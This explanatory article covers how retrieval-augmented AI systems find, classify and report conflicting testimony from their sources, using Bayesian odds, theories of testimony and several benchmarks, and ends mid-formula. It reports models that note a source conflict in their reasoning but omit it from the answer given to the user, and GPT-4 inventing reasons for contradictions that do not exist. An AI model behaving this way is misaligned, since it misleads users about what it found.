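# How an AI system should weigh and report conflicting testimony from its sources

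## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that receives documents from a search and uses them to answer questions. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search pages, and ChatGPT's web search both work this way. The documents often disagree, and the system then has to decide how much to trust each one and what to tell the reader about the disagreement.

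Suppose someone asks an AI system what year the railway bridge opened in Tarnbeck, an invented town. The system searches and finds four pages. A travel guide, a feature in the local newspaper and a bridge enthusiast's website all give 1931. The online catalogue of the county record office gives 1934. The system can answer in four ways.

| Form of answer | What the system does | What the reader might see |
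|---|---|---|
| Resolve | Gives one answer as the answer | "The bridge opened in 1931." |
| Hedge | Gives a leading answer with a stated degree of confidence | "Probably 1931, at about seven chances in eight." |
| Expose | Tells the reader that the sources disagree, who says what, and why they may differ | "Three popular sources give 1931, but the county record office gives 1934. The office may be dating a later formal ceremony." |
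| Decline | Tells the reader that the sources do not support an answer | "The available pages do not establish the year." |

A system can resolve the disagreement without siding with the majority. If it put more trust in the record office, it would answer "1934" just as flatly. An answer can also combine forms by exposing the disagreement and still naming the likelier year. The best form depends on the stakes as well as the evidence, so someone writing a pub quiz and someone writing the bridge's heritage application need different answers from the same four pages.

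### From the question to the answer

Between the question and the answer, a typical system goes through five steps.

1. Query. The system sends the user's question to a search engine, either as it stands or as several related queries that the model writes. Google, in its guide for website owners, calls the second method query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the extra queries might cover herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals.
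2. Search. The system looks for matches in an index. Many systems cut documents into passages beforehand and convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts of similar wording and subject. The search picks the passages whose numbers lie closest to the query's. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, used passages of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and lists of 1,024 numbers.
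3. Ranking. The system puts the candidates in order and keeps the best few, or few dozen.
4. Prompt. Software pastes the surviving passages into the prompt, the text that the model works from, next to the question and any instructions.
5. Generation. The model writes the answer one token at a time. It draws on the passages and also on its memory, meaning whatever its training left in its parameters. The system usually attaches links.

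Research agents repeat this loop many times. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes recent agents that compare findings across sources and backtrack when they find a conflict.

A disagreement between sources can be lost at any step, and the finished answer may show no sign of it. If the model includes the date it remembers in its extra queries ("Tarnbeck bridge 1931 opening"), the search will favour pages with that date. The record office's entry may be only three lines long and rank fourth, in which case a system that keeps three passages will drop it.

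Embeddings can obscure disagreement between sources. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1934" are almost the same sentence, so the lists of numbers that represent them are almost the same too. Many systems also filter out repetition, for example with Maximal Marginal Relevance, a method that marks down a passage if it resembles one already selected. Agrawal and colleagues point out that two documents with opposing views can share most of their vocabulary, in which case the method penalises keeping both. Their point is about opinions, but it also applies to dates, so a filter meant to add variety can remove the only page that disagrees. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tested search methods on debate and opinion-survey questions and concluded that current methods do not retrieve the full range of views.

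Even if all four pages reach the prompt, most pipelines treat the passages as consistent with one another, according to *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026). *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a query about vitamin D that retrieves a 2010 guideline of 400 international units and a 2020 guideline of 600–800. A conventional system joins the documents end to end and may write an inconsistent answer without flagging the conflict. A passage may also have lost its page's date and letterhead, which are the model's best means of telling a record office from a fan site.

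When writing its answer, a model can mention only one date even though it has both in its context. Agrawal and colleagues call the equivalent failure with opinions "artificial consensus", where the search finds a range of views but the generated text presents them as agreement.

The tone can change as well. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text without search and 1.5% with it. The share was 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews, which run on a different model. Some of the drop with search is presumably justified, since a model that has just looked something up has less reason to hedge. The comparison also does not separate questions on which the sources agreed from those on which they disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model.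 The figures are consistent with the worry that summaries drop caveats, but they do not establish it.

### Taking testimony and giving it

Testimony is a claim that someone accepts or considers on a source's word, without checking it directly. A source is where the claim comes from, such as a document's author, an outlet, a database, another AI agent, or the model's own memory. Nobody has the time or means to master every subject, as Marchal and colleagues note, so people have always depended on what scientists, journalists and others report. AI systems increasingly receive this testimony and pass on their own to readers.

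The reader therefore relies on the system roughly as the system relies on its pages, but has less evidence to judge by, because the reader usually sees only the answer. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes the change as a move from navigation, where people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, where they read a single answer in one voice. Someone who skims a list of four results at least has a chance of noticing that they give two different dates.

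Few people click through to the sources of an AI summary. In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center analyzed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. On search pages with an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when no summary appeared. That gap may partly reflect the kind of search, since questions and longer searches are more likely to trigger a summary.

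An experiment avoids this difficulty. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, gave about a thousand people a browser extension that removed Overviews from Google's results for a random share of them. They later estimated, in the online publication ProMarket, that an Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. Neither team examined whether a summary's sources agreed. But if readers seldom open the pages, the text of the answer is almost the only place they could learn of a conflict.

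The reader also can't easily find out how the system reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues describe the way current models weigh conflicting documents as "largely opaque". In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google tells people to check important information in more than one place. That is sound advice, but the click figures suggest that few people follow it.

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker, and their dispute applies to an AI system when it is the hearer. Reductionists, following David Hume, require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Their critics reply that this would permit believing a random blogger on an arbitrary website, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological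 Problems of Testimony* attributes to Elizabeth Fricker. The dispute probably matters less when a system has conflicting pages. Each page is a reason to doubt the others, so the presumption in favour of belief no longer settles which page to believe, and both camps would want grounds for preferring one.

### Conflict, reliability and dependence

A conflict exists when two or more sources make claims that cannot all be true of the same thing at the same time. The two vitamin D guidelines conflict as statements of what people should take today, but not as records of what the authorities advised in 2010 and in 2020. If one shopkeeper likes a tax and another dislikes it, their statements do not conflict, because each is reporting their own view. Error, change over time and ambiguity can all make pages seem to conflict, and a system has to tell these causes apart before it can respond sensibly.

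Reliability is the probability that a source's report on a given kind of question is correct. The definition specifies the kind of question because a source's reliability can vary from one kind to another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person's friends may be very reliable about the music they like and much less reliable about politics. Similarly, a record office may be very reliable about when a bridge opened but no help in judging whether the bridge is worth a detour.

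Dependence is the degree to which two sources share their information or their errors, from none to outright copying. For example, the travel guide may have taken its date from the newspaper.

False consensus is an answer that presents agreement the sources do not have, such as "Sources agree that the bridge opened in 1931." (Marchal and colleagues use the phrase for a problem in the sources themselves, where AI agents produce material that looks like the work of several independent sources.) False balance is an answer that presents a dispute as even when the evidence is much stronger on one side. If the 1934 date came from a forum user's guess and the other three pages were each based on the railway's own records, "Historians are divided between 1931 and 1934" would be false balance. The number of pages on each side may not reflect the strength of the evidence.

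### Odds and Bayes' rule

Judging that weight takes some arithmetic with probabilities and odds. A probability runs from 0 to 1. Odds express the same information as a ratio. A claim with probability $p$ has odds of $p$ to $1-p$, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability again, in this case $4/(4+1) = 0.8$.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

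$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The vertical bar means "given", so $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The left side is the odds after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

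In the bridge example, suppose that 1931 and 1934 are the only possible years and start out equally likely, and that each of the three popular pages has a reliability of 0.8. The newspaper then prints 1931 with probability 0.8 if the true year is 1931 and 0.2 if it is 1934. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds on 1931 rise from even to 4 to 1. If the three pages err independently, their ratios multiply to give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Now suppose the record office has a reliability of 0.9. Its entry of 1934 has probability 0.1 if the true year is 1931 and 0.9 if it is 1934, a ratio of 1/9. The final odds are 64/9, or about 7 to 1 in favour of 1931, which is a probability of 0.88 and the source of the "seven chances in eight" in the hedged answer.

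Every input can change the result:

- The starting odds. If a local history had already made 1931 a ten-to-one outsider, the same four pages would leave 1934 ahead, with a probability of about 0.58.
- The number of possible answers. If a mistaken page could have landed on any of ten wrong years with equal chance, the probability of its printing 1931 by mistake is 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the likelihood ratio for one popular page rises from 4 to 40.
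- Independence. If the guide and the enthusiast simply copied the newspaper, the three pages together contribute a factor of 4 and not 64, which tips the odds to 9 to 4 for 1934.

The reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 are made up, and a real system needs some way to obtain such numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David Owen, Jordan Howard Sobel and Alvin Goldman among those who used this kind of Bayesian reasoning to explain how a hearer can gain positive reasons for accepting testimony.

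### Four theories of combining claims

Bayes' rule handles one claim at a time and needs a probability for every input. Four other bodies of theory cover what it leaves out, or cases where several parties supply the probabilities.

Belief revision is the study of how to add a new claim to a set of beliefs while keeping the set consistent. In its standard form, the new claim takes priority and the other beliefs change as little as possible. This form suits cases where a trusted document contradicts something in the model's memory.

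Belief merging combines several sets of claims, none of which has to take priority over the others, into one consistent set. The rule for combining them is called a merging operator. This theory applies to a system that must build a single account of the bridge, including its date, builder and cost, from pages that agree on some of these details and differ on others.

Grossi and Pigozzi (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describe judgment aggregation as the study of how yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions "can, or cannot" combine into one collective stance. It is relevant to any system that splits its source pages into separate claims and takes a vote on each. According to Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, it grew out of political philosophy and voting theory, while belief merging began in AI as an extension of belief revision.

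Opinion pooling combines several probabilities for the same claim into one. If one source puts the chance of rain at 70% and another at 60%, the combined figure depends on the pooling rule. A system that hedges needs such a rule whenever its sources give their own degrees of confidence.

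## Finding a conflict and telling what kind it is

The four Tarnbeck pages are easy to compare because each gives one year in plain figures. Most pages put their claims inside longer sentences, and they write names, dates and units differently even when they agree. A system can find conflicts among such pages in four steps.

1. Split. Break each passage into claims that could each be true or false separately. "The 1,200-foot bridge opened in 1931 and was its designer's last work" contains three. Each claim has to make sense without its neighbours, so "It opened in 1931" becomes "The Tarnbeck railway bridge opened in 1931".
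2. Normalise. Put names, dates and units into one form. A length of 1,200 feet becomes 366 metres, and "the year after the 1930 flood" becomes 1931. The system should keep the precision of the original, because turning "April 1912" into 1 April 1912 would create a conflict with a page that gives 10 April.
3. Compare. Gather the claims about the same property of the same thing and check them in pairs. Gathering them first saves a lot of work, since $n$ claims make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten pages with twenty claims each make 19,900 pairs, but ten claims about the opening year make only 45.
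4. Test. Ask whether one person could accept both claims. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, had their annotators use this test to separate real disagreements from answers that merely differ.

When the user has asked a single factual question, the system can take a shortcut by answering it from each page alone and then comparing the answers.

*X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind and tests it on conflicts between Chinese and English documents, where a system also has to match names across two scripts. A model reads each document separately and extracts a candidate answer, and ordinary code then groups the candidates that match. If there is one group, the system gives that answer. If there are several, it lists the conflicting answers, and if there are none, it declines to answer. The test set, X-RAMDocs-ZHEN, has 300 examples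 adapted from RAMDocs, a dataset from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) that mixes ambiguous questions with misinformation and irrelevant documents.

The pipeline answered 96.7% of the examples correctly, but the documents were so formulaic ("the answer is ...") that simple pattern matching, without a model, scored 100%. Kang and colleagues then removed the stock phrases from 100 of the examples. Pattern matching fell to zero and the pipeline to 30%, while the same model reading all the documents in one prompt scored 65%. When given correct extractions, the rest of the pipeline still scored 100%, so the errors came from extracting the claims. The team tested only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one would probably extract better. Still, if a system fails to extract a claim, it can't find a conflict with that claim in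 later steps.

### Apparent conflicts and hidden ones

Many conflicts disappear when the system checks what each page is describing. If a user asks who has the biggest airport, one page may name King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia, which is the largest by land area, and another may name Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta, which is the busiest by passengers. A person can accept both. Counts can also differ because they are from different dates. One of the queries that Cattan and colleagues collected asks how many people have been on the International Space Station, and the results include 258 as of May 2022 and 279 as of March 2024, which can both be correct for their dates.

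Search engine snippets often leave out the information that would explain an apparent conflict. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues got snippets with 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a first car. Cattan and colleagues therefore gave their annotators and models longer extracts from the pages. A system that reads only snippets will report conflicts that it could have resolved by reading more of each page.

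Other conflicts are real but take some reasoning to find. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) collects 253 examples from Wikipedia articles that editors had tagged as inconsistent. In one example, the first passage gives the number of people who survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*. The second says that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died, which implies 764 survivors and contradicts the first passage. About 36% of the examples need reasoning like this.

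Checking claims in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one page dates the Tarnbeck bridge to 1931, a second dates a nearby tunnel to 1933, and a third mentions that the bridge opened a year after the tunnel. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) built 1,080 pairs of passages to test for conflicts of varying depth, many of which appear only after several steps of inference. In one example, the original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the town of Novo Jardim. In the altered version, Tocantins borders Mato Grosso, which contains Novo Jardim, so the two versions conflict even though no sentence in the altered one directly denies the original.

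Five models released in 2023 and 2024 detected a conflict in 64.5% of MAGIC's cases on average, and found every conflicting spot in only 40.5%. GPT-4o-mini did best, with 83.6% and 55.0%. Conflicts that took several steps of reasoning to find were harder than direct ones, and longer passages lowered both scores. But all 1,080 pairs contain a conflict, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "conflict" would get a perfect detection score.

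Two kinds of source can also conflict. Some systems search ordinary text alongside a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Tarnbeck bridge, opened, 1934). In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ConflictQA, in which the triples support one answer and the text another. On the 802 questions that either source alone could answer, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer 87% of the time when the sources agreed. That fell to 52% when the text was wrong and 32% when the triples were wrong, although the prompt included a warning that the evidence might conflict. The models tended to give the answer found in the terse triples.

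Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped 11 of the 12 models when the triples were wrong, but it could also make a model rely too much on the text. In one case, a correct triple put Richard Nixon's death in New York and a false passage put it in Los Angeles. GPT-4o named both cities when asked directly. After reasoning, it named only Los Angeles, explaining that the passage was more detailed. Exact matching marks both responses wrong, even though the first would have alerted a reader to the conflict. The drop in scores therefore includes both responses that accepted the wrong source and responses that reported both answers.

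### How often search results conflict

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) fetched up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions labeled unambiguous in an earlier dataset. For about 25% of the questions, different results led to different answers. One in ten questions had at least three answers.

The one-quarter figure depends on a loose definition of conflict. Liu and colleagues count a conflict whenever the results, read one at a time, yield different answers, even if the texts don't contradict each other. Their lead example is the question of when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out. Google returned dates in 2003 and 2011, and the difference may partly depend on what counts as an album. The labels are also somewhat noisy, since only one annotator judged each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions,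 agreement on whether a conflict existed was 0.615 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A quarter is a reasonable estimate of how often a system will find differing answers to a simple factual question on the open web, but it is probably too high for outright contradictions.

Contradictions may be rarer in company documents. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) found few contradictory passages in the naturally occurring logs of business systems, so the study had to create more for its tests.

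A system that looks for conflicts will also report some that do not exist. Hou and colleagues asked models whether pairs of Wikipedia passages contradicted each other. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 reported a contradiction in about 88% of the contradictory pairs. When the researchers edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 confirmed only 44% of the edited pairs as free of conflict and made up a reason why the rest clashed.

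GPT-4 was about 1.6 times as likely to give a warning when there was a conflict as when there wasn't (0.88/0.56). If a quarter of questions have a conflict, then by Bayes' rule a warning raises the probability of one from 25% to only 34%. This estimate combines two datasets, and the edited pairs were unusually hard because they had started out as contradictions. Newer models do much better on other tests. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini caught 90% of conflicts and raised a false alarm in under 4% of the cases without one. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 89%.

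### Five types and the answer each calls for

Once a system has found different answers, it has to work out why they differ. Cattan and colleagues propose five types, each with an expected behaviour modelled on how a person would typically respond. The last column shows the number of queries of each type in their dataset, CONFLICTS.

| Type | Example | Expected behaviour | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
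| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? ("10 April 1912" and "April 1912") | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? (It depends on the city) | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Report the debate and summarise the views neutrally | 115 |
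| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (35, 37 and 38) | Prefer the newest figure, and mention older ones if useful | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (4 April and 30 May 2017) | Ignore the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones | 5 |

Cattan and colleagues took their 458 queries from four existing datasets, with an average of 9.2 Google results per query. Two annotators with training in linguistics labelled every query independently and settled their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. They count 65% of the queries as conflicting, but that includes complementary information, all of which one person can accept. Without it, the share is 40%. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary searches return conflicting results, because Cattan and colleagues chose queries that were likely to produce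 conflicts.

They first asked models to name the type. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate at 65.3%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 60.5% and GPT-4o at 59.2%. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. People seem to find the task easier. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied the same five types to new material, and their reviewers agreed on the type for 95% of one set of examples and 83% of another.

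The second task was to write an answer. The models showed the expected behaviour in 59.4% to 68.3% of their answers with a plain prompt, and in 87.6% to 90.6% when the prompt included the correct type of conflict. The share of answers containing the correct fact hardly changed, so the label mainly improved how the models presented what they had found. Some of the gain may have come from telling the models what kind of answer would score well. The grader was itself a language model and disagreed with human judges on 11% of a sample, so small differences near the top of the range mean little.

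In practice, a system has to identify the type of conflict itself. It can do this in one step and write the answer in the next, which raised the scores to between 67.5% and 76.6%. The results by type for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, show where the gain came from.

| Type | Plain prompt | Type named first by the model | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
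| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement was on questions with conflicting opinions. With the plain prompt, the model often gave only one side of a debate, or gave several sides while clearly favouring one. The extra step doubled the score on these questions and slightly lowered it where the sources agreed. Cattan and colleagues read through 40 failures and found that the model often hedged needlessly on questions whose sources agreed or were merely of different ages. Supplying the correct conflict type helped least with outdated information and misinformation, where the system also has to pick the right source.

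These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores are now out of date. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reuses the dataset, with a fixed split of 52 queries for development and 406 for testing. The test set contains only four cases of misinformation. One of the study's measures, macro-F1, weights the five types equally, so a fifth of the score depends on those four queries.

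Studies of newer models suggest that they often recognise a conflict but fail to act on it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models contradictory records of a user's preferences. The models were better at describing the contradiction than at expressing suitable doubt or asking the question that would have settled it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested models with documents that contradicted their memory, and found that only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) also found evidence of recognition inside the models, whose activations distinguish conflicting passages from consistent versions of the same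 passages.

One remedy is to train models to write the steps down. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned four open models to judge each document, name the type of conflict and then answer or refuse. When the documents held no answer, the models' F1 score for refusals, which penalises both missed and needless ones, rose from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83. Training on the finished answers alone helped less.

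### Whether "misinformation" settles the dispute in advance

Someone has to decide that a page is wrong before labeling it misinformation, and the system is then supposed to ignore the page. This looks circular, because the system must settle the dispute before it can assign the type that was meant to help it handle the dispute. Complementary information is less of a problem, since a careful reader can see from the texts that two pages use "biggest" in different senses. Outdated information falls in between. Publication dates show which page is newer, but the reader must still judge whether the fact has changed or the newer page is mistaken.

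The right answer about the four Tarnbeck pages depends on why their dates conflict, and the pages could read exactly the same under each of three explanations. If the record office was dating a later ceremony, the pages are complementary and the answer should give both events. If historians have never settled the date, the case is one of conflicting opinions, the category Cattan and colleagues use for questions without a historical consensus, and the answer should describe the disagreement. If a clerk mistyped the year, the error is misinformation, and the answer should give 1931 without mentioning 1934.

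One point in favour of the category is that some errors can be explained from the sources themselves. In the *Prison Break* example, according to another search result, the season premiered on 4 April and concluded on 30 May. The page that gives 30 May as the release date is therefore probably giving the date of the last episode instead of the first. A reader could check that explanation, and an answer should not treat the two dates as rival views. "Misinformation" is a strong word for such a mistake, but Cattan and colleagues define it to include anything likely to be inaccurate.

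Hou and colleagues avoid the problem by treating their two passages as equally trustworthy. One passage gives the number of monks who know the recipe for Chartreuse as three and the other gives it as two, and an answer counts as fully correct only if it reports both numbers and favours neither. That is sensible when there is no reason to trust one source more than the other. As a general rule it would lead to false balance, because the *Prison Break* answer would have to present a simple mistake as possibly true.

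The system would do better to apply the misinformation label last. It can check for different meanings and different dates first, because the texts usually contain what it needs for both. If neither explains the disagreement, the conflict is factual and unexplained, and the system should call one side wrong only after judging the sources and finding a reason it could state. The order matters because wrongly dismissing a page as misinformation does more harm than wrongly reporting a conflict. A wrongly reported conflict gives the reader an unnecessary caveat, but the expected answer leaves out a dismissed page's claim, so the reader has no way to notice the error.

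## Judging how far to trust each source

When differences in meaning or date don't explain a conflict, the system has to judge how reliable the sources are. It often has to do this even when sources don't conflict. Suppose the travel guide is the only one of the four Tarnbeck pages to name the bridge's designer. The other pages neither support nor contradict the guide, so the system needs a policy for when to accept an unfamiliar source's claim.

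### Whether trust needs a reason

Reductionists hold that we need positive reasons to trust a source, and that those reasons can't themselves rest on somebody's word. Hume, in *Of Miracles*, traced all confidence in witnesses to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". On his view, people believe a kind of report because reports of that kind have usually matched the facts. Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Local reductionists ask only for evidence about this speaker on this occasion, which is easier to get. If a friend has several times told you about getting a new puppy, and you saw the puppy each time, you have grounds for believing the next such announcement.

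The main argument for reductionism is that the alternative permits gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Lackey's example of someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens. The notebook appears to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report or to trust it, and believing it seems irrational.

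The main objection to reductionism is that hardly anyone has the evidence it requires. C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody has the time to confirm enough reports first-hand, and that most attempts to check one person's word rely on another's. Local reductionism avoids this circularity, but it has trouble explaining why a traveller seems justified in following a stranger's directions to a hotel while knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

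Non-reductionists start from cases like the traveller's. Thomas Reid compared testimony to the senses, arguing that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. *T. Reid's argument*, a teaching page, quotes his reply to Hume that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in children and experience then restrains it. Tyler Burge's modern version, the Acceptance Principle, entitles a person to accept any intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The traveller can then follow the directions, but it is hard to see why the finder couldn't also believe the notebook.

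Neither default fits an AI system on the open web well. A language model can't meet the reductionist's condition, because it learned nearly everything it knows about newspapers and record offices from written testimony. It can run a calculation, but it can't go and see whether the hotel is there. Reid's default relies on a human inclination to tell the truth, but a web page may come from a program, or from someone paid to get it to the top of the search results.

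The encyclopedia also describes hybrid views, and one of these seems closest to what a system needs. On this view, if the speaker really is reliable, the hearer needs only weak reasons, enough to make reliance not irrational. For a web page, a weak reason might be that travel guides usually get such details right and their writers gain nothing by inventing a designer. The system could then pass on the name and attribute it to the guide. It should require stronger reasons if the page is meant to sell something or if a mistake would be serious.

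### Evidence about the source

Neither default settles which of two conflicting sources to believe, so the system needs evidence about the sources. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that could justify a layperson's choice between rival experts. An AI system can collect some evidence of each kind.

| Kind of evidence | What a machine can collect | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
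| The experts' arguments | Both sides' published reasoning, and whether each answers the other's objections | The reader may be unable to judge specialised premises |
| Agreement from other experts | The number of experts on each side | Some may only be repeating others |
| Ratings and credentials | Degrees, posts, accreditation, professional registers | Someone has to judge the bodies that award them |
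| Interests and biases | Funding statements, ownership, declared conflicts of interest | Undeclared interests, and biases that a whole field shares |
| Track record | Past claims alongside their outcomes | Many claims never get a public outcome |

A reader who can't fully follow two experts' arguments can still use them to judge whom to trust. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages a reply, Goldman thinks a layperson can take this as a sign of the first expert's greater expertise, even without being able to tell whether the answers are correct. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them. On the web, fluency is probably no sign of expertise at all, since a language model can make any page fluent.

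Evidence of a source's interests is often the easiest to find. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap could have causes other than bias, such as companies choosing to study their more promising drugs. Even so, a system reading a favourable study should look for the funding statement, which search snippets seldom include.

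Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of all, but a layperson who can't answer the questions in a field seems unable to mark an expert's answers. His solution is that some questions become easy with time. Almost nobody today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outdoors there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if onlookers don't understand it.

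An AI system with a search tool has an advantage over a juror, who, as Goldman notes, can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's past performance. The system can compare a forecaster's archived predictions with later events. For the Tarnbeck bridge, it would have to use a substitute, such as checking a sample of the record office's other dates against scanned documents.

### From a track record to odds

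Trust has to become a number before Bayes' rule can use it. If a question has two possible answers and a source of reliability $r$ is equally accurate whichever is true, its report multiplies the odds on its answer by

$$\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A source with a reliability of 0.65 multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, the source's answer now has a probability of 65%. A reliability of 0.5 gives a factor of 1, so the report changes nothing, and a lower reliability makes the reported answer less likely. For an unknown source, a strict reductionist would use a default reliability of 0.5, and a follower of Reid would use a higher one.

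The factor by which a source multiplies the odds rises steeply as its reliability approaches 1, from 9 at a reliability of 0.9 to 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. It takes four independent sources of reliability 0.65 to outweigh one of 0.9, since three multiply the odds by only 6.4. A system that slightly overrates the source it trusts most can therefore go badly wrong, while a similar error about a mediocre source does little harm.

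A short track record leaves a source's reliability very uncertain. A source that got 13 of 20 answers right has an observed reliability of 0.65, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.82. The factor by which its claim multiplies the odds could then be anywhere from 0.8, which counts slightly against the claim, to 4.5.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how six language models use records of this length. The prompts described an invented village where two people had forecast the river level, high or low, for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. If the two levels are equally likely, a reader should be about 90% confident in a new forecast from the first person and about 50% confident in one from the second, a gap of 40 points. The gap was 41 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 19 for GPT-5 and only 16 for Llama-3.3-70B,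 although the last two models could recall fairly closely how accurate the better forecaster had been.

Guan then had the forecasters endorse natural or spiritual explanations of local events, such as blaming a summer fever on the goat pens or on spirits of the burial ground. Five of the six models still favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points for natural explanations, but the gap was never more than 6 points for spiritual ones. Llama hardly used the forecasters' track records for either kind.

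Guan focuses on how the models distinguished natural from spiritual claims, but the size of the gap for natural claims is also surprising. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave a source's forecasting record about as much weight when judging its claims about the causes of village events as when judging its new forecasts. That seems like too much weight if reliability depends on the kind of question, since skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes fevers.

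The gap for spiritual claims may be small because the models treated the record as irrelevant to spirits, or because the claims were too implausible for any endorsement to make a difference. To separate the two possibilities, Guan asked the models to answer as lifelong villagers in a world where people take spirits to exist. Spiritual claims then started at between 26% and 63%, which left plenty of room to rise. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still gave the record much less weight on spiritual claims, and DeepSeek gave it somewhat less. In Qwen the difference disappeared, which fits the second possibility. The results for individual models are rough because there were only eight pairs of explanations and most models answered each villager prompt once.

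### When a report is surprising

A report is also evidence about its source's reliability, which this section has so far treated as fixed. If the travel guide said that the Tarnbeck bridge was two miles high, a sensible reader would doubt the height and then the guide's other claims. Hume described this as a "mutual destruction of belief and authority", and quoted a Roman saying that some stories would be unbelievable even from Cato, a statesman famous for his honesty.

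Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann put the idea into a simple model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A source is either reliable, in which case it reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its reports have no connection with the truth. Let $h$ be the probability of the claim before the report, $t$ the probability that the source is reliable, and $a$ the probability that an unreliable source would make this claim. After the report, the probability that the source is reliable is

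$$\frac{th}{th + (1-t)a}$$

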